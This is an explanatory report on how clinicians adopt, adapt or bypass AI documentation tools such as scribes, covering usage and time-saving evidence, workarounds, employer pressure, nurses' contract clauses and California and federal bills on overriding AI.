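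The notes could score well even if the therapists' complaints were right, because Amenyo and colleagues left out correctness, among other qualities, when they shortened an established instrument for rating clinical notes. A rater who knew nothing about the session would have had no reason to mark down "has anxiety", which is clear, relevant and concise.

Therapists reported spending almost the same time per note with the two tools, an average of 13.8 minutes with the custom model and 14.1 with Copilot. Because self-reported times are unreliable, a researcher also watched four therapists over video calls and timed 18 notes. Notes took an average of 9.6 minutes with the custom model and 7.8 when hand-written. Without one unusually complex note and one unusually short one, the averages were 8.8 and 8.4. The engineers calculate that they would have needed about 350 timed notes to detect a moderate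 difference, so the 18 notes rule out very little.

The team found a way to make the custom model faster to use. The two therapists who reported the best savings were typing very short scratch notes, so the team coached six others to do the same. Afterwards the six reported an average of 7.6 minutes. One had been spending 10 minutes on the scratch note alone and now finished the whole job in about six and a half. But when the researcher timed the four therapists, three of whom had been coached, they had gone back to writing long notes.

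DiMaio and colleagues treat this mainly as inefficient use and suggest, among other remedies, limiting how many words a therapist can enter. That would probably save time but reduce the therapist's control, because the model would write what the therapist left out. Amenyo and colleagues print a sample about a pupil learning to drink from a cup. The therapist's scratch note ends with a plan to follow up with a summer visit. Copilot's version adds that the visit is to assess progress and understand the differences between home and school, a plausible purpose that the therapist had not given. Some versions of the custom model that the engineers rejected also added that staff had taken all appropriate COVID-19 precautions, a stock sentence in the old notes.

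A therapist has a reason beyond habit to supply the details herself, because she has to sign the note and checking a sentence she didn't write may take as long as writing it.

### Fit between people, tasks and technology

Kupferschmidt and colleagues explain the results with the FITT framework ("Fit between Individuals, Task and Technology"). Ammenwerth, Iller and Mahler proposed it in *IT-adoption and the interaction of task, technology and individuals* (2006) to explain why the same software succeeds in one department and fails in another. They argue that adoption depends on how well each pair fits: user and task, user and tool, and task and tool. Earlier theories had neglected the fit between user and task, although people may dislike a task whatever tool they use for it.

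They developed the framework while looking back at a nursing record system that the university hospitals in Heidelberg introduced between 1998 and 2001. Two psychiatric wards and a dermatology ward adopted it without much trouble. On a paediatric ward, about half the users wanted to stop using it after three months.

| Fit between | Paediatric ward in Heidelberg | KidsAbility |
|---|---|---|
| Individual and task | The system forced nurses to document more, with no obvious benefit to them | Therapists valued their notes but disagreed about what a good one looks like |
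| Individual and technology | Many nurses were not used to computers | Some therapists felt they were losing control of the record, soon after learning another new system |
| Task and technology | Nurses used to writing at the bedside had no computers there | The tools needed scratch notes that many school-based therapists did not have |

Managers in Heidelberg reduced the number of items to document, allowed interim notes on paper, retrained staff and improved the software and hardware. Some months later the nurses were clearly more satisfied, though still less satisfied than nurses on the other wards. At KidsAbility the team switched models and coached the users, but neither account describes any cut in the forms. In FITT terms, the team worked on the technology and the individuals but did not change the task, which therapists complained about most.

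Users are not always right about the cause of a problem. Some Heidelberg nurses called the software unusable when part of the problem was that they did not accept the documentation it was for. Therapists who say that the note isn't the problem could also be mistaken, though the time figures from KidsAbility support their view.

The framework is more useful for sorting problems than for ranking them. Ammenwerth and colleagues doubt that anyone could use it to predict success precisely, and they had no measure of fit. The framework also has no separate category for the employer, and divides the employer's influence between the individual and the task. This makes it hard to apply to a case where therapists felt pressure to use a tool, because pressure can keep people using software that fits them badly.

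### What a better model would change

Llama 3 8B was small even in 2024, and models far stronger than GPT-4 have since been released. They would probably make fewer obvious errors, such as omitting recommendations or putting the family's news under Plan. Clearer instructions would help too. The sample Copilot prompt at KidsAbility asked for a SOAP note in bullet points without identifying details, but did not mention diagnoses. *When Reasoning Hurts* (2026), which tests recent models on writing SOAP notes from conversations, uses a prompt that tells the model not to invent diagnoses and to preserve uncertainty. A capable model could also copy a therapist's own layout from a few old notes, which would remove much of the reformatting.

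Even an improved model would lack whatever a therapist saw but did not type. It would still have to guess from a short scratch note, and its guesses may be harder to spot if the writing is better. One therapist also wondered how parents would react to recommendations from "some computer model", and improving the model would not settle that question.

KidsAbility later tried AutoScribe, an AI scribe that needs no scratch notes. *Analysis of Limitations of AI Tools for Pediatric Speech Language Pathology Documentation*, a University of Waterloo thesis, reports that AutoScribe helped some disciplines but worked poorly for speech therapists. It seemed unable to recognise their techniques or follow appointments built around play, and a transcript alone did not show how well a child had pronounced a sound. Notes improved when the researcher gave another model templates and definitions written with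 the therapists, though only a few clinicians had time to judge them. A scribe cannot help therapists in classrooms, where recording is impossible, and they would still have to write the separate visit notes.

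## How often do clinicians bypass or adapt these tools, and why?

In most of the large studies, clinicians who have an AI scribe use it in fewer than half of their visits, so the Ontario therapist who still wrote many of her notes unaided was fairly typical. Clinicians can also bypass the tool in less visible ways than leaving it off, as these hypothetical cases illustrate.

| What the clinician does | Hypothetical case | How usage logs count it |
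|---|---|---|
| Never uses the tool | An emergency doctor does not set up the app | No use |
| Uses it for some visits | A GP records new patients and types the follow-ups | Use in the recorded visits |
| Takes only some sections | A psychiatrist keeps the drafted history and writes the assessment | Use |
| Reshapes speech or input | A surgeon reads findings aloud for the microphone | Use |
| Edits heavily | A specialist rewrites two-thirds of the draft | Use, unless the supplier also reports how much text survived |
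| Keeps parallel notes | A nurse keeps a private list of things the draft might miss | Use |

Most figures on use come from such logs, which reveal more about who avoids a tool than about who struggles with it. Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, counted a visit as scribed if the note contained any AI-generated text, so a doctor who kept one sentence of the draft was counted the same as one who kept all of it. None of the large studies counted parallel notes or clinicians who change how they talk to suit the microphone.

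### Leaving the scribe off

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville gave more than 2,400 clinicians access to an ambient scribe on a single day in January 2025. It did not require them to train, see more patients or use the tool. Wright, Nall and colleagues (2025) report in *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* that 1,223 had tried it by the end of March. In the last week of March, 20.1% of visit notes included scribed text.

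People who sign up for a trial use scribes more, but not much more. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), UCLA researchers randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla, or neither for two months. Physicians used DAX in 33.5% of 24,696 visits and Nabla in 29.5% of 23,653. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reports that about 15% of the physicians who received a scribe never used it. An earlier version of the trial paper, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, says the team recruited partly through referrals from departmental leaders, so some participants may have been less keen than others.

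The largest comparison, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, JAMA, April 2026), followed 1,809 clinicians with access to a scribe at five US academic health systems and 6,772 colleagues without one. The researchers report that 577 of those with access, about 32%, used the scribe in at least half of their visits. They had no usage figures for 452 clinicians with access, so the true share could be anywhere from 32% to 57%. Among those with figures, the share was 43%.

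Emergency doctors use scribes less. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, studied 14 emergency departments in one US health system, where 166 of 329 clinicians used the scribe during the study. The median user had it draft 16.2% of notes, and nobody used it for all of them. About a quarter of the 17,780 recordings never became a note. Use grew a lot afterwards. A year later, 202 of 414 clinicians were active users, and 77% of them, still only about 38% of all the clinicians, used the scribe for more than 40% of their notes.

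At Stanford's emergency department, doctors chose to use an AI scribe for 18.2% of 10,344 visits over 13 months. An average like that can include a small group of doctors who use the scribe far more than the rest. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* summarises an earlier count from the same department, in which the top tenth of users accounted for 70.5% of the scribed visits.

The highest rates of use come from small pilots. In *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes* (2025), 45 physicians used a scribe in 55% of their visits. Harvey, Morita and colleagues encouraged 79 volunteers in Hawaii to use one as much as possible, and 57% reached the target of using it for 60% of their notes (*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*).

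### Taking part of the draft

Guo and colleagues concluded from their interviews at Irvine that clinicians often edit extensively or use the scribe only for the sections they find reliable. In the UC Davis pilot, Taylor and colleagues found that physicians changed a median of 9% of the AI's words, but the amount depended heavily on specialty. The figure was 8% for family doctors, 22% for paediatricians and 34% for ear, nose and throat specialists. The Hawaii volunteers reported that, of 494 notes they rated, 84% needed changes to less than a quarter of the text and 8% needed changes to more than half.

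A product that suits a family doctor may leave a surgeon to rewrite a third of the note, and a hospital-wide average will not accurately describe either doctor's experience.

### What the trials found on time and burnout

In the UCLA trial, physicians given Nabla reduced their time per note by 9.5% compared with the control group. The reduction for DAX was 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance. These averages include physicians who never turned the scribe on, so they understate the effect on those who used it.

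Both groups reported less burnout, with scores improving by 2.8 points with DAX and 2.7 with Nabla on a questionnaire scored from 10 (worst) to 50 (best). Physicians also reported a lighter workload, although the Nabla result was borderline. The physicians knew whether they had a scribe, which may have influenced their answers, and the researchers want larger trials to confirm the findings. Still, the DAX group felt better without measurably saving time, so scribes may have benefits for clinicians besides saving time. In the 14 emergency departments, 82% of patients gave their doctor the top rating for listening when the doctor used the scribe, compared with 77% when the doctor did not.

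In 2025, Afshar, Baumann and colleagues ran a stepped-wedge trial of an ambient AI scribe, in which every participant eventually got the tool but started at a randomly assigned time. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* summarises the results for 66 practitioners over 24 weeks. With the scribe, practitioners spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes, and their scores for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 on a five-point scale. Work outside working hours fell by half an hour a day, but that result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of days.

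The practitioners used the scribe for 38% of the notes in this trial, but the total includes notes they wrote before they had access. If they had access for half of the 24 weeks on average, as the usual design of such a trial would imply, they used the scribe for roughly three-quarters of the notes they wrote during that time.

In a non-randomised study, Rotenstein and colleagues compared changes in time use among clinicians who gained access with changes among colleagues without it over the same months. Access was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient care, a 10% reduction, and 13 fewer minutes in the electronic record overall. Work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. Clinicians with access saw about one extra patient every two weeks, though none of the five institutions required them to.

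The choice of product also matters. In *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), physicians tried two scribes in random order. One saved them more time and left them more satisfied, though both reduced burnout.

### When does a draft save time?

The time a tool saves on a visit is the time the clinician would need to write the note unaided, minus the time she spends preparing input (asking for consent, starting the recording and saying findings aloud), reviewing the draft and correcting it. The figures below are invented to illustrate this calculation.

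| Minutes per visit | Long note | Short note |
|---|---|---|
| Writing unaided | 8 | 2 |
| Preparing input | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reviewing the draft | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Correcting the draft | 2 | 1 |
| Time saved | 3 | −1 |

An AI scribe slows doctors down on a short note such as "knee better, continue exercises", which they could type before the draft appears. It can also slow them down on a long note if they have to rewrite the draft, and some Vanderbilt clinicians left the scribe off for patients with many complicated problems.

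Suppose a doctor has ten visits, four with long notes and six with short ones, and the scribe saves her 3 minutes on each long note but adds 1 minute to each short one. If she uses it only for the long notes, she saves 12 minutes. If her clinic makes her use it every time, she saves 12 − 6 = 6 minutes. A manager who compares compulsory use with having no scribe will see a success, though the doctor would save twice as much if she could choose when to use it.

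Free choice saves more time than compulsory use only if the doctor is reasonably good at telling the two kinds of visit apart. If she picked four visits at random, she would save 2.4 minutes on average, which is less than under compulsory use. If she used the scribe for only two of the four long notes and none of the short ones, she would save 6 minutes, no more than under compulsory use.

The evidence is mixed on how well clinicians choose when to use these tools. Surveyed users at Vanderbilt thought they saved 6 minutes per visit, while Lobentanzer's review describes measured savings of under a minute per note. The review also cites a study of 252 physicians in which 86.5% believed their documentation time had fallen, but their beliefs did not match the measured changes. The Hawaii volunteers reported saving hours a week outside the clinic, while logs showed that the heaviest users spent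 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes.

Doctors can overestimate the total time saved and still know which visits suit the scribe. The Stanford figures suggest that emergency doctors partly do. They used it in about 40% of telemedicine visits, where it saved the most time (110 seconds a visit), and in about 10% of triage and lobby visits, where it saved the least. The main department doesn't fit this pattern, because doctors there also used the scribe in only about 10% of visits, yet it saved 69 seconds when they did. They may have missed chances to save time, or they may have picked the few visits where it would work.

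The calculation also leaves out the people who read the note later. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, describes a study in which clinicians using AI scribes spent less time on documentation but their notes were longer. Notes in the Hawaii pilot grew by 7%, though Stanford's became shorter.

### Would everyone gain from using the scribe more?

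In the JAMA study, clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits cut documentation time by 27 minutes per eight scheduled hours, compared with 10 minutes for others with access. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* quotes Lisa Rotenstein, the lead author, on the value of helping clinicians become comfortable enough to get the "full benefits via frequent use". *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* also links some benefits to using the scribe in a higher share of visits. A manager could easily conclude from this that everyone should use the scribe more, and that a target would help.

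The JAMA figures alone don't support that conclusion, because a clinician who uses a scribe three times as often as a colleague will save three times as much time even if each use saves the same amount. Preiksaitis and colleagues tested this at Stanford by comparing the time saved per visit. Doctors who used the scribe most saved 72 seconds each time they used it and the rest saved 64, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nobody knows what the lighter users would have saved in the visits where they chose not to use it.

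Heavy users are also self-selected. At four of the five institutions in the JAMA study, clinicians opted in to having a scribe and then decided how much to use it. Before they got the scribe, the heavy users spent 2.85 hours on documentation per eight scheduled hours, compared with 2.61 for the others, so they had about 14 more minutes to cut. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) also found that the physicians who saved the most time had started with relatively high documentation time. There are exceptions, such as the clinician in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* who was already efficient but reported that "this is saving me 15 min a day".

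Comparing clinicians with their own past removes fixed differences such as typing speed, but it can't rule out reverse causation, because doctors will keep using the scribe if they find it saves time and stop if it doesn't. If that explains the light users, a usage target would mostly add visits in which the scribe loses the doctor a minute.

However, with practice, the scribe may start to save time on short notes too. Suppose that, after a month of using it for everything, the doctor with ten visits has learned to check short drafts a minute and a half faster. The scribe then saves half a minute on each short note, and using it every time saves 15 minutes. If she had never tried it on short notes, she would still be saving 12. The growth in use in the 14 emergency departments is consistent with this kind of learning, although the software may also have improved. Still, *Impact of an Ambient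 AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, a study that timed clinicians by direct observation, found uneven gains even among experienced users.

The UCLA and stepped-wedge trials can't show whether using a scribe more saves more time, because they randomised access and let practitioners decide how much to use it. A better trial would ask a randomly chosen group of clinicians to use the scribe in every suitable visit for two months, let them choose freely afterwards, and measure their time throughout. For now, the evidence supports giving clinicians access and helping them try the scribe in more kinds of visit. The evidence for requiring them to use it in all visits is much weaker.

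### Judgement, inconvenience and risk

Hospital staff were getting round software long before AI scribes arrived. The best-known study of this is *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008) by Koppel and colleagues. A workaround is an unofficial way of getting work done that departs from the procedure a system prescribes. In the five hospitals studied, nurses were supposed to scan barcodes on the patient's wristband and the drug so that the computer could confirm they matched. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes to carts, doorframes or their own belt rings and scanned those instead.

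Koppel and colleagues identified 15 types of workaround to barcode medication systems and 31 types of cause. The causes included soaked or chewed wristbands, flat scanner batteries and drugs with no barcode. Nurses overrode the system's alerts for 4.2% of patients and 10.3% of medications. The researchers largely blamed the system's design and its poor fit with ward routines, but warned that the workarounds could lead to wrong drugs or doses.

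Choosing not to use an AI scribe is less dangerous than scanning a patient's barcode from a doorframe instead of their wristband. Barcode scanning is a safety check, and a nurse who works around it removes that check. A doctor who writes her own note returns to the ordinary way of working, and where scribe use is voluntary she isn't departing from any procedure. The safety check on a scribe is the clinician's review of the draft, so the closest equivalent to the barcode workaround is signing a draft unread, which is recorded in usage logs as successful use.

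Doctors often override drug safety alerts, but the override rate alone does not show whether they were right to do so. A review by van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that outpatient prescribers had overridden about 53% of roughly 157,000 alerts, and judged about half of those overrides appropriate. The proportion judged appropriate ranged from 92% for allergy warnings to 12% for advice on adjusting doses to kidney function.

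When doctors use a scribe in 30% of visits, the reasons they give for not using it in the rest are a better guide to their judgement than the rate. Wright and colleagues collected such reasons at Vanderbilt from surveys, direct feedback and visits to clinics, though they did not count how often each came up. Some reflect judgement about the patient or the note, such as finding that the scribe missed the nuances of a discussion about consent. In the English evaluation, *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, a hospital doctor described dictating a letter as the way of thinking a case through, which is a professional reason to keep dictating even if the scribe is faster.

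Other reasons were practical. The Vanderbilt scribe did not work on Android phones, and some clinicians had no time to set it up or did not know it existed. In *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* (2025), 22 Californian physicians also named the lack of a device as a barrier, along with poor performance for patients who did not speak English. Language seems to have mattered less later at Stanford, where 20% of visits with the scribe and 22% of visits without it needed an interpreter. A hospital can fix most of these obstacles, and treating them as resistance from clinicians would be a mistake.

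Clinicians often stop using these tools out of both inconvenience and judgement. A doctor who stops because editing takes longer than typing is making a sensible decision about her time, but a better template might change her mind. Kupferschmidt and colleagues heard both kinds of reason from therapists at KidsAbility about the same tools.

Some ways of avoiding a scribe create risk. Some Vanderbilt clinicians preferred to carry text forward from the previous note, which the scribe did not support and which can spread old errors. Kashiouris and colleagues found copied text in 9.4% of scribed notes and 18.3% of other notes, so the scribe may have been the safer option. Parallel notes can keep information out of the official record. If a nurse keeps her doubts about a patient's story on a private list, the colleague on the next shift will not see them, and the official record will make her seem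 more certain than she was.

Pressure to use the scribe could make it more common for clinicians to sign drafts without reading them, which is the riskiest shortcut. On a busy afternoon, a doctor with a free choice can type three lines herself instead of checking three paragraphs. If she has to use the scribe, signing the draft unread is the quickest way left to finish. The usage studies did not measure unread signing, so how often it happens is unknown.

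## How does use become compulsory, and when can staff refuse?

Employers can make staff use an AI documentation tool in four main ways. They can require it in a written rule, set the record system to run the tool by default, monitor staff or give them targets, or plan the working day around the time the tool should save. Only the first is an order, so under the other three a doctor may be officially free to write her own notes but still find it hard to do so. Most of the documented disputes from 2025 and 2026 come from American nursing and concern other kinds of AI, such as scheduling software, but they show how each kind of pressure works.

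### Written rules

There is no clear public case from 2025 or 2026 of a health employer formally ordering its clinicians to use an AI scribe. Some employers may have done so without announcing it, and nobody appears to have counted them. Clinicians in the large studies, such as those at Vanderbilt, mostly had a choice about using one. *Before AI scribes become mandatory, medicine should look at the black box* (Lewis, 2026), an opinion piece in a hospital trade magazine, treats compulsory use as a future development.

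Formal mandates are probably uncommon, but published research is a poor guide to how common they are, because a hospital that has already ordered everyone to use a product has less reason to run a trial of it. The results on time and burnout also come largely from people who could stop using an AI scribe when it didn't suit them, so they may not hold for people who can't.

Staff can feel obliged to use a tool even when no rule requires it, as some of the KidsAbility therapists did. Liz Ortega, a member of the California State Assembly, told Capitol Weekly that nurses and other healthcare workers described being pushed to use AI more and more, and that "the expectation from their bosses was to follow the output". She was promoting a bill on the subject and passing on what others had told her, so her account is evidence that the complaint exists but not of how common it is.

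### Defaults in the record system

A default is what software does unless someone changes it. A clinic could, for example, set its record system to start recording when a visit begins and to open the note with an AI draft already in it. A doctor who wanted to write her own note would have to stop the recording and delete the draft every time, and on a busy day many doctors would keep the draft.

AI can become compulsory without a written rule when it is built into a record system, although no documented case of this involves a scribe. Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts* reports that AI already runs in the background of Epic, a record system that holds information on 325 million patients. Hannah Drummond, a nurse and union representative at Mission Hospital in North Carolina, told the outlet that there is an option to opt out of Epic's AI, but the article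 does not specify whether the nurse or the hospital makes that choice. If only the hospital can switch the features off, nurses have no more say than they would under a written rule.

Wells and Park (2026) describe a nurse in this position in *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They call her Susan and say she is a fictional composite of real nurses' experiences. In one twelve-hour shift she deals with at least eight kinds of AI. In one room she tries to make sense of AI-written chart summaries and AI-generated orders, looks for errors and suggests corrections.

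Susan did not ask for the summaries. Someone has to start a scribe's recording, but the summaries appear when a nurse opens the chart, whether she wants them or not. She can ignore a summary, but if the next shift will rely on it, ignoring a mistake in it is hardly responsible. Even a clinician who never uses a scribe will read notes that colleagues drafted with one.

Wells and Park listed AI tools using focus groups with nurses, industry sources and news reports, then revised the list using feedback from a workshop. They left out older scoring systems that add up points under fixed rules, and examined three products closely: a scheduling system, a patient-monitoring device and Epic's charting tools. They argue that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without guidance on who is responsible for errors. Their method is good at finding problems that a vendor's accuracy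 figures would miss, but it can't show how many nurses have them. Susan, the nurse in their story, is a composite, so her story doesn't show that any one nurse encountered all eight kinds of AI in a single night.

### Monitoring and targets

The clearest recent dispute over monitoring concerns telephone advice nurses at Kaiser Permanente, California's largest private employer. In July 2026, seven current and former nurses told The Markup (*Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare*, 2026) that managers routinely criticised nurses, or called them to evaluation meetings, for spending more than 15 minutes on a call, and that call time counted towards a monthly performance score. They also said that Kaiser used software to predict each day whether they were being unproductive, and that AI systems had rated their empathy and tone of voice.

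One nurse spoke to an elderly woman who cared for her own daughter and had just learned that she had terminal cancer. The nurse wanted to comfort her but held back for fear of a reprimand. Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, a nurse and union steward, stayed on the line for more than an hour with a suicidal man until the police arrived, knowing that the call would throw off her average call time for weeks. She had accompanied colleagues to meetings where managers found nothing wrong with a call except its length, but she had not seen anyone lose their job over it.

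Kaiser denies using average call time to assess performance or enforce limits, and a spokesperson said that people review the results of its quality tools. The company would not give details of its internal systems, so outsiders cannot settle the disagreement. The nurses' accounts also appeared as their union, the California Nurses Association, was opening contract talks for 25,000 Kaiser nurses, about 1,000 of them in call centres. But several nurses described the same practice, and one of them changed how she treated a patient because of it. Nurses who believe that managers are timing their calls are likely to hurry, even if that belief is wrong.

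Scribes could produce the same pressure, since usage logs already record who uses them and how often. The Hawaii pilot set its volunteers a usage target. There is no documented case of an employer using such a target in performance reviews, but it would be easy to do. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) describes a September 2026 survey in which 65% of hospital nursing professionals reported behavioural tracking, a term that covers much more than documentation.

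### Schedules that count on the saving

In August and September 2023, Bundy and colleagues interviewed 12 primary care physicians, chosen from 116, about DAX Copilot, the Microsoft scribe later used in the UCLA trial. Most said it cut their documentation time, and some felt more engaged with their patients. However, some were uneasy that their employer might ask them to see more patients if it made the tool mandatory, though this had not happened.

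No study has documented a clinic that lengthened its appointment lists because of a scribe and then held doctors to them, but longer lists would be a very effective way to compel use. The hypothetical doctor with ten visits a day, four of them with long notes, needs 44 minutes a day to write all her notes unaided and 32 if she uses the scribe for the long ones. If her clinic fills the 12 minutes she saves with another appointment, she is still free to go back to typing, but she will spend an extra hour of her own time on notes every week.

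The problem gets worse if the clinic overestimates the time saved. A manager who relied on clinicians' own estimates, such as the 6 minutes per visit at Vanderbilt, would take an hour out of the doctor's day, but based on measured savings she would probably gain less than ten minutes. She would run even later if patients refused recording.

Scheduling software shows how little a right to override can mean, though it raises a different issue from rotas that assume staff will write notes faster. Since 2023, HCA Healthcare, the largest US hospital chain, has introduced Timpani, a scheduling tool developed with the data company Palantir, at about 130 of its 190 sites. *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises a Wired investigation in which Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse and union leader in Florida, said she had requested 50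 shifts over four months and got a different one more than half the time. She and five nurses at other sites complained about the tool, and some nurses said it scheduled too few experienced staff. *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (Twenter, 2026) also reported complaints about staffing and ignored preferences at several sites.

HCA says nursing leaders, not the software, make the final decisions. In Wells and Park's composite case, Susan spends a week looking for someone who can override the scheduling system and finds nobody. Both accounts could be true, because a manager may have the authority to change a shift but be unreachable to the nurse who needs the change, or have no spare staff to replace her.

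### Why employers want wide use

Hospitals have understandable reasons to want all staff to use the same tool. *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*, from the management consultancy McKinsey, lists the problems hospitals hope AI will ease: staff shortages, sicker patients, rising demand and growing paperwork. In its survey of more than 500 US nurses, nearly 65% were using more AI tools than a year earlier. Wells and Park call the nursing shortage a myth, but even a fully staffed ward would have a reason to cut paperwork.

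Cost is another reason to make use compulsory. If a hospital pays a flat fee for every clinician and a third of them use the scribe regularly, each regular user costs three times the listed price. The hospital could require everyone to use it, but buying fewer licences is cheaper and avoids annoying staff. A low rate of use is therefore a weak argument for a mandate unless the other clinicians would also benefit. They might, if the scribe becomes faster to use with practice, but no trial has tested this properly.

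Consistency is a stronger reason to require barcode scanning or a shared electronic record than to require an AI scribe. A hospital needs every nurse to scan drug barcodes because an unscanned dose has missed a safety check. It also needs every clinician to use the same electronic record so that the night shift can find their notes. Colleagues have the same access to a note in that record whether a clinician typed it or a scribe drafted it. Employers can get consistent notes by requiring certain headings or facts and letting clinicians choose how to write them.

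McKinsey concludes that AI has reached nursing mostly as an add-on and has left the basics of care much as they were. It recommends redesigning nursing work from end to end instead of just adding tools. This may well be the way to get real savings, but it also makes an optional tool hard to refuse, because a redesigned shift may no longer include time to do the work the old way.

### What nurses have won in contracts

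American nurses have begun to bargain over AI. At Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh, where SEIU Healthcare Pennsylvania represents about 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners, nurses voted 99% in favour of authorising a strike, mainly over staffing. On 26 October 2026 they ratified a contract that runs until October 2029. *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* (Goldstein, 2026) lists an agreement on AI among its terms. The owner's statement on the deal mentioned wages and benefits but not AI.

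The AI agreement at Allegheny General was a first for that hospital but not for American hospitals, although the headline of the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026) calls it "a first". Fortune (2026) reported a tentative deal in February with similar protections for more than 4,000 nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian, after New York City's largest nursing strike in decades. According to AJMC (2026), nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai had ratified contracts with AI safeguards a few days earlier. Mission Hospital's nurses settled theirs in 2024.

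| Agreement | The AI clause as reported | Reported by | What the report leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission Hospital, 2024 | The hospital will not use AI without the union's approval | Healthcare Brew, citing the union | What counts as AI, and whether the clause covers features already in the record system |
| Montefiore and Mount Sinai, February 2026 | "safeguards against artificial intelligence" | AJMC | What the safeguards are |
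| NewYork-Presbyterian, February 2026 | "safeguards on the use of artificial intelligence" | Fortune | What the safeguards are |
| Allegheny General, October 2026 | An agreement "to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgment" | Goldstein | Whether a nurse may decline a tool, and who settles disputes |

These descriptions come from journalists and unions, and small differences in the wording of the actual clauses could matter a great deal. A promise to protect staffing ratios should stop a hospital from using AI to justify giving each nurse more patients, a concern similar to physicians' fear about their schedules. A promise to protect clinical judgement probably lets nurses reject an AI recommendation, but neither promise clearly lets them leave a documentation tool switched off.

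Mission's clause is much stronger if the union describes it accurately, because it lets nurses stop a tool before it is introduced. But the right belongs to the union, so the clause doesn't help a nurse who dislikes a tool the union has approved or wants one it has blocked.

### The California bills

Ortega's bill, AB 2575, passed its final vote in the California Assembly by 51 to 16 on 31 August 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. The final text, published in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), would have barred employers from retaliating against patient-care staff "based solely on" a decision to override or rely on a clinical decision support system. Workers could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner, who could have investigated, ordered temporary relief and issued citations. The bill also covered liability for harm caused by such systems.

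The protection would have worked well for a nurse who ignored a wrong sepsis alert, but much less well for a doctor with an AI scribe. The bill defined a clinical decision support system as AI that produces "a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis" to aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. A scribe that suggests diagnoses might qualify, but one that only writes up the conversation probably would not. A doctor who refuses to switch the scribe on also has no output to override.

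AB 2575 even preserved the worker's duty to follow the employer's written policies, except those that forbid staff to override the system. It made no exception for policies that require staff to use the system, so an order to use the scribe at every visit, with freedom to correct its drafts, would probably have been lawful. The word "solely" would also have let an employer act against a worker by citing lateness or poor record-keeping alongside the override.

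Earlier versions of the California bill were broader. The California Assembly's committee analysis describes a version that protected staff who overrode "technology" or complied with it, and would have given them information about the AI tools they used. A later analysis from the California Legislature describes a version that expressly authorised workers to override an output when their judgement required it. The final version declared only a state policy that workers be "free to use their professional judgment".

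A second bill, AB 1979, would stop health facilities from using AI to independently perform clinical functions that the law reserves for licensed professionals, and licensing boards would enforce it (Paubox, 2026). KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that hospital groups, health plans and technology companies opposed the bill, objecting that its definition of AI was too broad and could cover tools that are already regulated and widely used. The California Nurses Association sponsored it, and its members were picketing Kaiser hospitals over AI the same week. Both reports predate Newsom's decision, so the bill's final status is unconfirmed. If he signed it, it takes effect in January 2027. It would prevent a hospital from replacing a nurse's assessment with software, but not from using a scribe whose drafts a clinician reviews and signs, because that scribe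 does not act independently.

A third bill, SB 947, concerns management more than medicine. It revives the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Newsom vetoed in 2025, and had passed the state Senate by June 2026, Marr (2026) reports in *Punching In*. It was one of several bills that had cleared one chamber by then, on subjects including automated discipline and workplace surveillance. Rules on automated discipline are more relevant to the Kaiser nurses' complaints than a right to override clinical advice, because those nurses feared being scored.

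### The right to override and the right to decline

National Nurses United, a US union, surveyed 2,300 of its members in 2024, and 29% of respondents said they could not override AI with their own clinical judgement, according to Healthcare Brew. The union has campaigned against AI in hospitals, and its respondents may not be typical. At a Senate hearing reported by MeriTalk, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts also said that some nurses need permission to override decision software.

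Markey's Right to Override Act, introduced in October 2025, would require healthcare organisations to let clinicians override AI decision systems promptly. According to PolicySoup's *Right to Override Act*, employers would also have to train staff and set up a committee on these systems that includes non-managers. The text from the US Congress lists "an adverse evaluation or performance review" as a form of retaliation, which would help a nurse whose employer gives her a poor review but does not discipline her. The bill was still in committee in June 2026. Like AB 2575, it covers decision support, so it would protect a doctor who rejects a tool's advice more clearly than one who declines to use a scribe.

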